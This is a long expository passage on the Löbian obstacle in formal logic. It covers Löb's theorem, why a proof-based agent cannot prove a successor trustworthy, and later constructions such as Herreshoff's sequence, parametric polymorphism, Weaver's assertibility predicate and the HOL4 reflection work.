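The agent doesn't cross, so it gets 0. Starting the search with the best outcome doesn't help, because the same argument still applies. In effect, the agent concludes that it would cross only if its reasoning were broken, in which case crossing would be disastrous. It could reject this conclusion if it could prove that its system is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

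## Why an agent cannot prove its successor trustworthy: the Löbian obstacle (2011 to 2013)

The agent in the Troll Bridge problem stays off the bridge because it can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. The same limitation affects an agent that wants to build a successor. In a 2011 talk, Yudkowsky asked how a program could replace itself with a better one that accepts just as much mathematics, given a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Benja Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) examined a toy version of the problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents, which MIRI published in October 2013, analyzed the difficulty in detail and named it the Löbian obstacle.

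### Proof, truth and consistency

A formal system has a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from earlier ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. Checking a proof requires no understanding of what the sentences mean, so a computer can do it. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms cover adding and multiplying whole numbers and reasoning by induction. From here on, T stands for any system that includes PA and has axioms that a computer can list.

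T is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, but not the reverse. For example, if PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a system that is consistent but unsound. An agent that reasoned with this system would never contradict itself, but it might act on a false conclusion. A parent that intends to rely on its successor's proofs therefore needs the successor's proof system to be sound.

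PA is a theory about numbers, but it can also express facts about proofs. The trick, which *Using the Gödel sentence to prove the incompleteness theorem* outlines, is to give every sentence and every proof a code number. Whether one number codes a proof of the sentence that another number codes is then a question of arithmetic, and a calculation can settle it, just as a calculation can settle whether a number is prime. Let □A be the arithmetical sentence meaning "some number codes a proof of A in T". The claim that T is sound about A is then

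□A → A

or "if T proves A, then A is true". T is sound if this holds for every sentence A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns the weaker property of consistency. If T is consistent, then T cannot prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that this limits only what T itself can prove. Mathematicians can often establish a system's consistency by another conclusive argument or prove it in a system with stronger axioms. An agent that reasons only within T can do neither.

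### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem goes further, stating that if T can prove □A → A, then T can prove A. For example, if T cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then it also cannot prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true". T can prove that its own proofs of a sentence are reliable only when it can already prove the sentence, so the guarantee is of no use.

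The proof relies on three facts about T:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because it can carry out the calculation that checks the proof.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A yields a proof of B.
- T proves □A → □□A, because the argument that any proof can be checked is itself one that T can carry out.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself:

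L ↔ (□L → A)

In words, L is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then A". Gödel's coding makes such sentences possible, much as a program can print its own text. If T proves □A → A, then T can derive each of these lines.

1. L → (□L → A). This is half of the definition of L.
2. □L → □(□L → A). T has proved line 1, so anyone with a proof of L could extend it to a proof of □L → A.
3. □L → (□□L → □A). A proof of □L → A, together with a proof of □L, gives a proof of A.
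4. □L → □□L. If L has a proof, T can check that proof, which shows that □L has a proof too.
5. □L → □A. Lines 3 and 4 together mean that a proof of L would lead to a proof of A.
6. □L → A. The assumption allows T to go from "A is provable" to A. No other line uses the assumption.
7. L. By definition, L is equivalent to line 6.
8. □L. T has just proved L, and it can check that proof.
9. A. This follows from lines 6 and 8.

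The theorem applies to any statement A, whether or not A is true. *Open technical problem*, a post about finding a more intuitive proof, compares the theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy. If reasoners believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will end up believing it.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is 0 = 1. T can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1. A system that proved □A → A for every A would prove every sentence.

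### An agent that acts only on proof

A small task with two registers in a computer's memory illustrates Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model. The agent gets $20 if the registers end up holding two numbers that add up to 8 and have a product of 12, gets nothing if it leaves things as they were, and loses $1,000 if it causes any other result. With these payoffs, an agent that might be wrong should act only if it is more than 98% sure of success. The agent in the model follows a stricter rule. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action will either reach the goal or leave things undisturbed, and otherwise it does nothing.

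We can think of the agent as a suggester and a verifier. The suggester may use any method, including guesswork, to come up with actions and proofs, because the verifier checks every proof before the agent acts. This works because logic is monotonic, meaning that further information never invalidates a proof. Yudkowsky pointed out, in the discussion under his announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, that the separation would fail for agents that maximise expected utility, since new evidence can overturn a judgement of probability. The obstacle also depends on the demand for proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that it doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge.

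One of the actions open to the agent is to build a successor. Suppose the successor has a better suggester but the same verifier, so it also acts only on proofs in T. Let Safe(b) mean that action b would reach the goal or leave things undisturbed. Before the parent can start the successor, it has to prove that doing so is safe, and the natural argument goes like this:

1. The successor performs an action b only if it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T. The parent can prove this by reading the successor's code.
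2. So if the successor performs b, then □Safe(b).
3. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. So whatever the successor does will reach the goal or leave things undisturbed. If it finds no proof, it will do nothing, which is also safe.

The third line is the assumption that whatever the successor proves is true. The parent needs this assumption for every action the successor might take, but by Löb's theorem the parent can prove it only for actions it can already prove safe. The parent could have approved those actions itself, without a successor.

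The problem arises even in the simple arithmetic of the registers. Suppose the successor could write the numbers 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but have a product of 15. It would write them only if it had a proof that 3 × 5 = 12. The parent can easily prove that 3 × 5 is not 12, so it only has to show that T does not prove that 3 × 5 = 12. But that would require proving that T is consistent. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) explains that when the system can refute a sentence A, the soundness claim for A amounts to the claim that the system is consistent.

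The parent can easily avoid the problem in this tiny task. It could find 2 and 6 itself, or build a successor that multiplies the two numbers before writing them. The parent can prove that a multiplication routine works without assuming that T is sound. But these solutions aren't available when no routine calculation can show whether an action is safe. Building another agent is such an action, and a successor meant to keep improving itself will have reason to do it.

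### A chain of weaker successors

The parent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T+1 be T with extra axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 extend T+1 in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T+3 can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T+2, because the third line of the argument is now one of its axioms. That successor can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. The agent using T can't approve another agent that uses T, so the chain stops there unless its successor uses something weaker than T.

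Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to use proofs to make repeated rewrites safe, but in this chain every rewrite uses up a level of axioms. A designer who wants to allow a hundred rewrites has to start the agent at T+100 or higher, and the agent can't raise that limit later. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* identifies this repeated loss of mathematical strength as the basic problem.

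The hydra game illustrates what a successor loses. A hydra is a branching tree. The player cuts off one head at a time, and after each cut the hydra may grow many new copies of part of what is left. The player still always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but it cannot prove the general statement that covers every height. PA+1 can, because PA proves that it has a proof for each height, and the extra axioms in PA+1 guarantee that all those proofs are right. If the safety of some action depended on the general statement, an agent using PA+1 could take the action, but its successor using PA would have to refuse.

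An agent can't escape the decline by building a successor with equal or stronger axioms. Such a successor can prove everything the parent can. If the parent could show this and also prove that all the successor's proofs are true, it would have proved that its own proofs are true.

Another idea is to start the chain at an infinite level. Infinite ordinals extend the counting numbers, and the smallest, ω, comes after every finite number. Let T+ω contain the axioms of T+n for every finite n. An agent using T+ω can prove that any one of these systems is sound, so it can approve a successor using T+1,000 or T+1,000,000. But it has to choose a particular n, and the chain of successors from then on is finite.

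Starting at a higher ordinal only postpones the choice of a finite level. An agent that starts at T+(ω+2) can pass through T+(ω+1) and T+ω, but its next successor must drop to some finite level. If that level is T+1,000, the whole chain has 1,003 successors, ending with the one that uses T. The agent can make the chain as long as it likes by choosing a higher finite level, but the chain must end, whatever the starting ordinal, because any strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

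### Three principles that conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the obstacle to a combination of three principles that each seem reasonable. One is the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions. In their model, the parent may reason about the successor's actions in general, but not about a particular action it knows is coming. For example, the parent may check that the successor's motors move only when the verifier has a valid proof, but it is not allowed to simulate the successor to find out what it will do.

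The tiling principle requires that an agent be able to approve building agents similar to itself, and the naturalistic principle requires that it think of itself as part of the world. A parent agent must therefore treat a proof in its successor's memory like any other event in its environment, and it needs a reason to take that event as evidence that the proof's conclusion is true.

Abandoning any of these principles would remove the obstacle but create another problem. Without the Vingean principle, the parent could check each of the successor's proofs instead of assuming that they are all sound. But it would then have to follow all of the successor's thinking, which defeats the purpose of having a cleverer successor. Without the tiling principle, the parent could accept the declining chain. An agent that did not regard its reasoning as part of the world could take the reliability of its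 future reasoning for granted, but an agent deciding whether to edit its own code can hardly leave that code out of its model of the world.

### Four kinds of trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe four things they want from an agent's formal system. Indefinitely tiling trust would let an agent approve a successor that can approve another, and so on forever, without the agents' mathematical strength ever falling below some fixed level. Naturalistic trust would let an agent rely on a proof found by another machine in its environment. Reflective trust would let it act on knowing that it could prove something, without first producing the proof. Coherent quantified belief would let it accept a general statement if it had proved that every instance of the statement is provable.

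Weaver shows how odd it is to lack naturalistic trust. He imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant uses the same formal system as the machine, and the machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly. The assistant reports that it has proved a sentence the machine needs before it may act. The machine now knows that the sentence is provable, but not that it is true. To accept the sentence, it must check the full proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

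A machine that lacks reflective trust is in the same position with respect to itself. In *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, an interview by Luke Muehlhauser (2014), then MIRI's director, Weaver gives the example of someone who must be sure that a spaceship won't blow up before she builds it. She has an idea for a proof, but the details are tedious, so she writes a program to fill them in and check them, and she proves that the program works correctly. When the program succeeds, she knows that there is a proof that the ship won't blow up, but she still doesn't know that the ship won't blow up. Checking the proof by hand would only waste time in this case, but in others it might be impossible, because a short argument can establish that an astronomically long proof exists.

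Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a system could be designed to have coherent quantified belief. Weaver proved that no consistent system of the relevant kind can have it in general. The proof uses A(g), the statement that the number g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T.

1. For any particular g, a calculation settles whether g codes a proof of 0 = 1.
2. If it doesn't, T can carry out the calculation, so T proves A(g).
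3. If it does, T is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so T proves A(g) in this case too.
4. So T proves A(g) for every g, and T can establish this by going through the same argument.
5. If T had coherent quantified belief, it would go on to prove that no number at all codes a proof of 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem it can't do unless it is inconsistent.

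Weaver had come across a similar puzzle years earlier, in a dispute among logicians over exactly how much mathematics someone could accept if they believed only in sets that can be built up step by step from the whole numbers. Weaver's *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* raised a general difficulty for any attempt to answer this question, in a passage that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later quoted. If we can show that a rational person would accept every statement in some collection, then that person should be able to see this too. They could then go beyond the collection, for instance by asserting that it is consistent, so the collection was not a complete account of what they would accept.

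Weaver considered several replies. The person might be unable to grasp an infinite collection as a whole, or might lack the language to express its consistency. Or the person might see that each statement has an acceptable proof but be unable to go from this to accepting all of the statements. Weaver found it "difficult to imagine a plausible set of beliefs" that would rule out this last step, but his 2013 proof shows that a consistent agent whose reasoning coincides with a formal system like T sometimes can't take it. A person can respond that no fixed list of axioms captures everything they would accept. This response isn't available to the agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, because its designers gave it a fixed list, which is specified in its code.

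### Letting the agent act on "there is a proof"

The agent can't infer A from □A, but it may not need to. Its designers could change its rule for acting so that whenever it may act on A, it may also act on □A. This is consistent with Löb's theorem, because the agent still doesn't infer A from □A. The spaceship builder could start work as soon as her program succeeded, and the machine could act on its assistant's report. Weaver notes that this is enough to deal with naturalistic and reflective trust.

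However, the new rule doesn't help an agent that has proved A ∨ □A, meaning that either A is true or A is provable, without knowing which. Either would allow it to act, but it has proved neither separately. Weaver credits this version of the problem to Cameron Freer. In the Muehlhauser interview, he describes a builder who has proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the ship won't blow up, and that if it is false, there is a proof that the ship won't blow up. The hypothesis is unsolved, so she can't tell which case she is in and can't build the ship. The rule also fails to provide coherent quantified belief. An agent may know that each instance of a general statement is provable without knowing that the general statement itself is provable, which is what the rule requires.

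Weaver rejects letting an agent ignore every "it is provable that" in a sentence and act on what remains, because this can turn a truth into a falsehood. For example, PA can prove "if PA proves that it is consistent, then PA is inconsistent". Deleting the reference to provability leaves "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is false if PA is consistent.

A more promising idea is to build the repetition into the rule itself. Let OK(b) be the condition on which the agent may perform action b, and define it as

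OK(b) ↔ Safe(b) ∨ □OK(b)

The agent may then perform b if b is safe or provably OK. The condition therefore covers actions that are safe, provably safe, provably provably safe, and so on. It also covers actions that the agent knows only to be either safe or provably safe. The hope is that tracing any approval back through these layers will eventually lead to an action that really is safe.

This hope fails because of Löb's theorem. By the second half of the definition, if OK(b) is provable, then OK(b) holds. This follows from the definition alone, so T proves □OK(b) → OK(b). By Löb's theorem, T then proves OK(b) for every action b, regardless of whether b is safe. The rule would therefore permit an agent to write 3 and 5 in the registers and lose $1,000.

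## Attempts to restore trust within logic (2012 to 2026)

Löb's theorem stops a consistent agent from proving that its own proof system is sound, but not from proving something slightly different, such as that a closely related system is sound. Most attempts to get round the Löbian obstacle involve finding such a substitute, which must be strong enough to justify building a successor but too weak for Löb's theorem to apply.

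### A sequence of theories with no last member

If each successor uses a lower level of axioms, the chain of successors has to stop at the lowest level. Marcello Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory proves that the next one is sound. An agent using T₀ can build a successor that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₂, and this can continue indefinitely.

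Let ψ(n) mean that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC set theory. The theory Tₙ consists of PA and, for every statement A, the axiom

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁A → A)

where □ₙ₊₁A means that Tₙ₊₁ proves A. If ZFC is consistent, Tₙ can confirm ψ(n) for its own n by a calculation. It can then drop the condition and conclude that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. But PA can't prove ψ(n) for all n at once, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. This gap keeps the sequence from collapsing into a single theory that proves its own soundness.

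The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves that ZFC is inconsistent.

1. Suppose PA proves P. Every Tₙ includes PA, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves S.
2. By its extra axiom, Tₙ then proves "if ψ(n), then S".
3. If ψ(n) is false, n codes a contradiction in ZFC, so S is true in that case too. Tₙ therefore proves S.
4. This holds for every n, so P is true. PA can follow this argument, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
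5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. Steps 1 to 3 now show, without any supposition, that every Tₙ proves S.

An agent using one of these theories could check number after number without finding the contradiction and still be certain that one exists. If it had to press a button at some point, it could decide to wait until a computer search found a contradiction in ZFC, and it could prove that it would eventually press the button. But if ZFC is consistent, the search never ends and the agent never presses it.

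### A count that falls at each handover

Benja Fallenstein's method, parametric polymorphism, uses the same theory for every agent. It adds a symbol κ for a whole number whose value the axioms leave open. For every statement A(κ), the theory has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□A(κ) → A(κ − 1))

where □ means provable in this same theory. The agent may therefore conclude something slightly weaker than what a proof establishes. Löb's theorem requires a step from "A is provable" back to exactly the same A. The axiom allows this only for statements that don't mention κ, and only if κ is greater than 0, which the theory can't prove.

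Let Safe(b, k) mean that nothing goes wrong in the k steps after action b. The agent performs b only if it can prove Safe(b, κ). It wants to build a successor with the same theory and rule, and it can see that the construction itself, which takes one step, is harmless.

1. If κ is 0, the agent has no steps to worry about.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will perform an action c only if it has proved Safe(c, κ).
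3. By the axiom, Safe(c, κ − 1) is then true.
4. One harmless step followed by κ − 1 safe steps makes κ safe steps, so the agent may build the successor.

The successor can use the same argument to build another agent, and no agent in the chain has weaker axioms than the one before. The axioms are also true for every value of κ, by induction. They require nothing when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is 5, everything the theory proves holds for 5, which is all they require when κ is 6. Someone outside the system can therefore see that the chain is safe for any number of steps.

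The agent itself can prove safety only for κ steps, and it can't prove that κ is greater than 0. This restricts the goals it can delegate. "Nothing goes wrong for κ steps" is trivially true when κ is 0, but "the button gets pressed within κ steps" is false when κ is 0, so the agent can't prove that a handover will achieve this. Weaver considers both constructions clever but thinks their "nonstandard flavor" is probably unavoidable.

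### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent's only goal is to get a certain button pressed, no matter when. It can press the button today or do nothing, in which case it will be in exactly the same position tomorrow. In the version that Fallenstein and Soares analyse, the agent presses the button by default and may do something else only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good.

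Suppose also that the agent may assume that whatever its own proof system proves is true. It can then argue as follows.

1. If the agent does nothing today, tomorrow's self will either press the button or have a proof that doing nothing is at least as good.
2. If tomorrow's self presses the button, the goal is achieved.
3. If tomorrow's self has a proof, the proof is correct, so the button will get pressed later.
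4. Doing nothing today is therefore as good as pressing.

The agent does nothing. The same argument is available every day, so the button never gets pressed.

A system with this assumption is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, so its bad decisions are unsurprising. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, however the agent's proofs work. If the agent uses plain ZFC instead, it can't take step 3, so it presses the button. The same lack of trust prevents it from justifying an obviously safe rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

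Herreshoff's sequence brings back the procrastination paradox. If the agent on day n uses Tₙ, it can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so it can rely on anything the next day's agent proves. Each day, the agent proves that the button will be pressed later and so doesn't press it, which means the button is never pressed and the proven statement is false every day.

No other choice of ψ would help. Yudkowsky (2013) presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. Their axioms can be true only of a number system with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a system the button is pressed, but on a day numbered by one of these extra "numbers", which nobody will ever reach. Yudkowsky calls the result the Procrastination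 Theorem.

The paradox also requires an agent that is indifferent to delay. If the agent even slightly preferred the button to be pressed sooner, doing nothing today would be worse than pressing it.

### Trusting a successor about some statements only

In December 2013, Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found a sequence of theories without false beliefs. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, replaces soundness in Herreshoff's axiom with consistency. If we call the new theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, Uₙ consists of PA and the single axiom

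ψ(n) → Uₙ₊₁ is consistent

Each theory can again confirm ψ(n) for its own n, so it proves that the next theory is consistent. PA can't prove that every theory in the sequence does this. If it could, a version of Löb's argument would show that U₀ is inconsistent.

An agent only needs to know that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent to accept proofs in Uₙ₊₁ of statements that a single counterexample would refute. One such statement is "the agent never destroys the world", assuming that a computer could in principle simulate the world. If the statement is false, the world has been destroyed by some particular day, and a long enough calculation would confirm it. Uₙ₊₁ could prove the result of that calculation, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that the agent never destroys the world.

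No finite amount of checking could refute the statement "The button gets pressed on some day", so an agent using Uₙ can't accept it just because a successor has proved it. The argument for waiting therefore fails, and the agent presses the button.

The proof that the new theories are consistent is unusual because it starts by supposing that ZFC is not.

1. Suppose, while reasoning in ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. There is then a smallest n that codes a contradiction. ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Uₙ is empty and Uₙ proves the same things as PA.
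2. Uₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and so on back to U₀ in finitely many steps. ZFC can prove that all these theories are consistent.
3. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, U₀ is consistent. Put the other way round, if U₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
4. If U₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify its contradiction and would go on to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

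So if ZFC is consistent, U₀ is too, and so are all the later theories, because an inconsistent theory would make the one before it inconsistent. Every extra axiom is therefore true, and the theories are sound.

Each handover still loses a little strength, since Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent and Uₙ₊₁ can't prove this about itself. But logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and ordinals can't decrease forever, so by this measure the loss stops after finitely many handovers. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA, which would mean that the ordinal never falls.

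The drawback is that an agent can trust its successor only about goals whose failure would show up at some definite time. Fallenstein and Soares extend this to an agent that adds up utility over an infinite future, as long as it discounts later steps. Suppose utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Everything after step 10 then adds at most 1/1024 to the total, so if an action is worse than the default by 0.01, a calculation covering the first ten steps is enough to reveal it. A finite calculation would therefore refute the statement "this action is at least as good as the default" if it were false, so the agent can accept a successor's proof of it.

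They could not adapt their argument to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. The machine can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent, in which case carrying on might lead it to an optimal policy by luck.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver adds a new predicate to the agent's language. Assert(A) means that A has a perfect rational justification. Two of the principles that govern it are

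A → Assert(A)

∀n Assert(A(n)) ↔ Assert(∀n A(n))

Weaver's logic omits Assert(A) → A, the reverse of the first principle. Adopting it would mean affirming that every justification is valid, including justifications that rely on it, and Weaver regards this as circular. For a similar reason, the logic also omits the assumption that a statement about assertibility must be either true or false.

A sentence L that means "L is not assertible" shows why this matters. If L were true, it would be assertible by the first principle, which contradicts what L means. So L is false. The missing principle, that anything assertible is true, would then imply that L is not assertible. But that is what L means, so L would be both true and false. Without the missing principle, the reasoning ends with L being false, without a contradiction.

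Another axiom states that all the system's basic axioms are assertible. Weaver shows that the system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the agent can't infer A from "A is assertible".

Weaver makes this useful by letting Assert(A) permit any action that A would permit. If the agent knows that every instance of a general statement is provable, it can infer that every instance is assertible, and therefore that the general statement is too. If it knows only that A is either true or provable, it can infer that A is assertible, because this follows in both cases. The agent may then act as A would permit, although it still can't conclude that A is true.

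Defining an action as OK if it is safe or provably OK permits every action. Weaver's rule doesn't have this defect. He proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system can't prove that a false arithmetical statement is assertible, or assertibly assertible, and so on. An agent using it therefore could not justify writing 3 and 5 as two numbers whose product is 12. Consistency alone would not be enough, because if the underlying system is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, Weaver's system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

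Delegation is harder, because the agent has to approve its successor's judgements in advance. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. His alternative uses an endless list of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. The first agent may act if it can prove that its action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible through κ₁ layers, where two layers mean that it is assertible that the statement is assertible. The second agent needs only κ₂ layers. Reasoning about the second agent's proofs adds one layer, which gives the first agent exactly the κ₁ layers it needs.

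Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so the κs can't all have ordinary values. The system is still consistent, because a contradiction would involve only finitely many of the κs. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number.

The first agent must also prove that the second will do something. But activating a third agent counts as doing something, so these conditions appear to let every agent pass the task on, and the goal might never be achieved. Weaver doesn't discuss this possibility.

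### A version that a computer has checked

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) presents a related construction in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). The construction uses an outer copy of the logic, in which HOL4 reasons, and an inner copy, which is a description of HOL inside the outer one. Given a statement, the software produces a proof in the outer logic that if the inner logic proves the statement, then the statement is true. It can do this even for false statements because the outer logic has an extra assumption. Löb's theorem would forbid this if the two copies had the same axioms.

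The method assumes that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size of infinity too large to reach from smaller sizes by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. A collection of this size can serve as a complete universe of sets in which to interpret the inner logic. Proofs in the inner logic can't use the assumption, so the method by itself justifies only one level of trust.

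*Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes a further approach called model polymorphism. Its example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with any new version, including one with a different replacement mechanism. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The operating system installs v only if it has a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested inaccessible cardinals implies Safe(t, v).

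1. Engineers verify the first version, v₀, apart from its replacement mechanism. This gives Safe(0, v₀).
2. Suppose there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals. One of them provides a universe for the inner logic, which still contains t others. Any version v that v₀ installs therefore satisfies Safe(t, v).
3. Since v₀ installs only versions that are safe for t more updates, it is itself safe for t + 1 updates.
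4. So for every t, the existence of t nested inaccessible cardinals implies Safe(t, v₀).

The conclusion has the form that the operating system requires of its replacement, so the next version's proof can use the same argument. Each level of trust uses up one cardinal, but it also leaves one fewer update to consider. Concluding that v₀ is safe for any number of updates requires assuming that, for every t, there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar show that this is possible if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption but one that set theorists commonly study.

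Fallenstein and Kumar's method could also allow a proof checker to grow stronger. Milawa, an earlier theorem prover, replaces its whole checker only when given a proof that the old one could prove everything the new one accepts. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest instead requiring a proof that the new checker is sound, which would let it prove more than the old one.

The software handles the reflection principles, but Fallenstein and Kumar did not build a self-modifying system with it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the main difficulty they had not expected from the earlier theory came from a feature of HOL that lets one definition apply to many types of object. The next goal was to build toy agents inside HOL. Kumar (2017) described proofs about AI systems in general as premature because it was still unclear what to prove, but thought formal methods could already help with reasoning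 about more powerful agents.

These constructions differ in how fully they meet the four demands that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out in 2013. The table's last column covers relying on another machine's proof, acting on the knowledge that a proof exists, and accepting a general statement because every instance is provable.

| Construction | Endless chain of successors | The other three demands |
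|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's sequence | Yes | For proofs in later theories |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for safety over κ steps | With κ reduced by one |
| Fallenstein's sound sequence | Yes, for goals whose failure would show up at a definite time | For proofs of such statements in later theories |
| Weaver's assertibility | Yes, with counts that have no ordinary values | As grounds for acting, not for belief |
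| Model polymorphism | Yes, given enough inaccessible cardinals | For proofs that assume one cardinal fewer |

Weaver proved that no consistent system can have coherent quantified belief about its own proofs, but a theory in either sequence can still have such belief about proofs in the next theory.

All five attempts specify what an agent may believe or which actions it may take, but leave the choice among permitted actions to some other method. Fallenstein and Soares come closest to giving a rule for choosing, because their agent must prove that an action is at least as good as a default. But the agent will accept the first such action it finds, however small the improvement.

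### Removing introspection

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often describe rational agents with simple logics of knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the standard logics fail for agents that can consider sentences about themselves. The standard logic of belief assumes that an agent believes the logical consequences of its beliefs, never believes a contradiction, and believes everything the logic proves. It also assumes positive introspection, meaning that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it.

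These assumptions, together with self-referential sentences, are enough to derive a version of Löb's theorem with "the agent believes" in place of "provable". The logic proves that the agent doesn't believe a contradiction. It also proves "if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true", because the condition is never met. The agent believes everything the logic proves, so it believes this conditional, and by Löb's theorem it then believes the contradiction.

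Ahrenbach removes positive introspection and also negative introspection, the axiom that if an agent doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't. A new axiom, Reasonable Belief, replaces them. It says that if an agent believes a statement, it doesn't believe that it doesn't know the statement. A weaker version requires only that the agent doesn't *know* that it doesn't know the statement. Löb's theorem no longer follows for belief, but the agent may believe something without believing that it does.

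The logic of knowledge still leads to a contradiction. Ahrenbach keeps the assumptions that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows everything the logic proves. The problem arises with the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Therefore the agent doesn't know it, which makes the sentence true. But this reasoning is a proof in the logic, so the agent does know the sentence. The contradiction uses neither kind of introspection. Ahrenbach's arguments that the new logics are safe don't cover it, because they concern Löb's theorem and the axioms without self-referential sentences.

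The logics also don't represent successors or actions, and they don't let an agent infer that its beliefs are true. They therefore meet none of the four demands from 2013. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents based on them would cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Changes that carry proofs

A designer can avoid the question of self-trust by leaving the proof checker outside the part of the system that changes. Amin (2026) proposes this in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* for programs that can inspect and modify themselves. A proposer, possibly a person or a language model, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. A small trusted checker, the gate, admits the change only if the evidence meets a stated policy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has the same split between an untrusted source of ideas and a strict verifier.

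Amin's example is a tower of interpreters, each of which runs the program on the level below. A program can change the rules by which the level above runs it. The policy allows only conservative extensions, which may add new behaviour but must preserve what the old rules already did. Whoever proposes a change must supply a proof that it is a conservative extension, in a form that the theorem prover Lean can check.

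One accepted change lets a number act as a function that multiplies its arguments. After this change, (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, and (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof could show that it preserves the old behaviour.

A program can also change the gate's policy, but only if the gate one level up accepts the change. The Lean checker stays fixed and examines each proof in full, so the tower never relies on inferring that a statement is true merely because something has proved it.

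This achieves endless tiling for one property, since every version of the system remains a conservative extension of the original. It doesn't meet the other three demands, because it gives the system no way to rely on a proof that it hasn't checked. It also works only for changes that leave old behaviour alone, whereas a self-improving agent will often have reason to replace bad behaviour with better. And the gate doesn't compare one change with another, so it would admit a useless new feature as readily as a valuable one. Amin's open questions include the proof theory of repeated reflection and which combinations of system and gate can't work at all.

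## Agents that assign probabilities to their own reasoning (2013 to 2026)

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its own proofs. An agent that reasons with probabilities may only need to believe that about 90% of the statements it will regard as 90% likely are true, rather than that all its future conclusions are. It too may be unable to endorse its own reasoning exactly, but it might still trust its judgement to within a very small error.

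### Where the proof of Löb's theorem fails

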